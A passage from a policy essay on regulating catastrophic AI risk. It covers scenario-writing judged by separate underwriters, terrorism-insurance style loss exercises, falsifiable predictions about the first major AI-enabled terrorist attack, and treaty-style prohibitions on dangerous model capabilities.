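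Separating the writers from the underwriters is the best feature of the design, because a vivid story cannot trigger restrictions unless people who did not write it also find it likely enough. Suppose a regulator will restrict AI if the expected loss exceeds $1 billion a year, and the current estimate is $600 million. A writer then describes a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the underwriters think it would happen once in 1,000 years, it adds $1 billion a year and pushes the estimate over the limit. If they think it would happen once in 100,000 years, it adds only $10 million a year, and the estimate stays under the limit.

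Carpenter and colleagues prove that speculation gives better estimates than history alone, but their proof depends heavily on its assumptions. They assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, although there are no real events to correct those errors. They also assume that the average size of a catastrophe is finite, which would be false in the heavy-tailed example above if its rows went on forever. They acknowledge that the writers may favour dramatic or familiar disasters, that some events will remain unimagined, and that malicious people could learn from the published stories.

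Fear of an imagined disaster can also lead to a real one. CTC Sentinel (2026) describes how the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 influenced President Bush's thinking after the September 11 attacks. Fear that Iraq would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction then helped bring about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, the war and the conflict that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians, while terrorists managed only crude weapons that killed few people. The article still argues that AI and synthetic biology may now make the old fear realistic.

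Insurers already do part of what Carpenter and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. For its 2024 survey of terrorism insurance, the US Treasury described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and specified the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The paper proposes that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

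The exercise is practical because an insurer can look up which buildings and employers it covers near that corner. But the Treasury asked only what the attack would cost, so the answers cover the severity axis of a risk matrix and not the likelihood axis. The bomb's effects also stop about 10 kilometres away, whereas a cyberattack that spreads through shared software has no such boundary. Most of the harm from a pandemic would not appear in an insurer's losses. The method therefore suits local AI disasters, such as an attack on one city's power supply, much better than global ones.

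### Predictions that could fail

Another response is to make predictions that events could prove wrong. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine predictions of this kind about how the first major terrorist attack with AI help may occur. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defined such an attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws.

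Casper expects the attackers to use either a model whose developer controls access but has weak safeguards, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. If investigators instead trace the attack to a well-protected model, the prediction will be clearly wrong. An expert's estimate of a 0.3% chance of catastrophe can't be shown to be wrong so clearly, because it is compatible with either outcome.

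The main objection to such predictions is that they describe how an attack would happen, not how likely it is. Casper sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already, but says it is hard to be specific about timing. A correct prediction may also be weak evidence. Suppose that under Casper's account there is a 90% chance that the attackers use an open or poorly protected model. Under a rival account the chance might still be 80%, because most available models are of those kinds. If the attackers do use such a model, the odds in favour of Casper's account over the rival rise by only an eighth.

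People would have to wait for a disaster to learn whether a prediction was right, unless they test the same ideas on smaller events, of which there are many. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, who described using leading AI systems to improve their weapons, tactics and security. None of these uses had led to a mass-casualty attack of the kind that AI safety experts fear. Investigators could already record which models such groups use and how they get past the safeguards, and compare the findings with the predictions.

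The smaller events might still differ from the large one. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have usually preferred cheap and reliable technology to sophisticated inventions. A record of such groups would then provide little evidence about the rare group that tries something new.

### Limits without a probability

The last response is to prohibit some risks. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which treat some dangers as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. A government can ban a weapon without estimating the yearly chance of its use. A similar rule for AI might forbid the release of any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, however good its safeguards.

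This avoids false precision and, like a risk threshold, commits a company in advance. It suits irreversible harms best, because nobody could correct a mistaken estimate after an extinction.

A limit on risk cannot be absolute, because forbidding any chance of catastrophe above zero would forbid everything. Once the limit allows some chance, someone has to estimate it. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators against imposing the strictest rules merely because someone has imagined the end of the world. A workable limit therefore has to apply to something inspectors can observe, such as a capability or an action.

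Even then, the treaties are an imperfect guide, because a landmine has one purpose, while a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably also help with harmful work, as Casper notes. A strict limit would block some useful and harmless models, and a developer could still cross it unknowingly if its tests missed a prohibited ability. Governments would have to decide how much benefit to give up for protection whose value they cannot measure.
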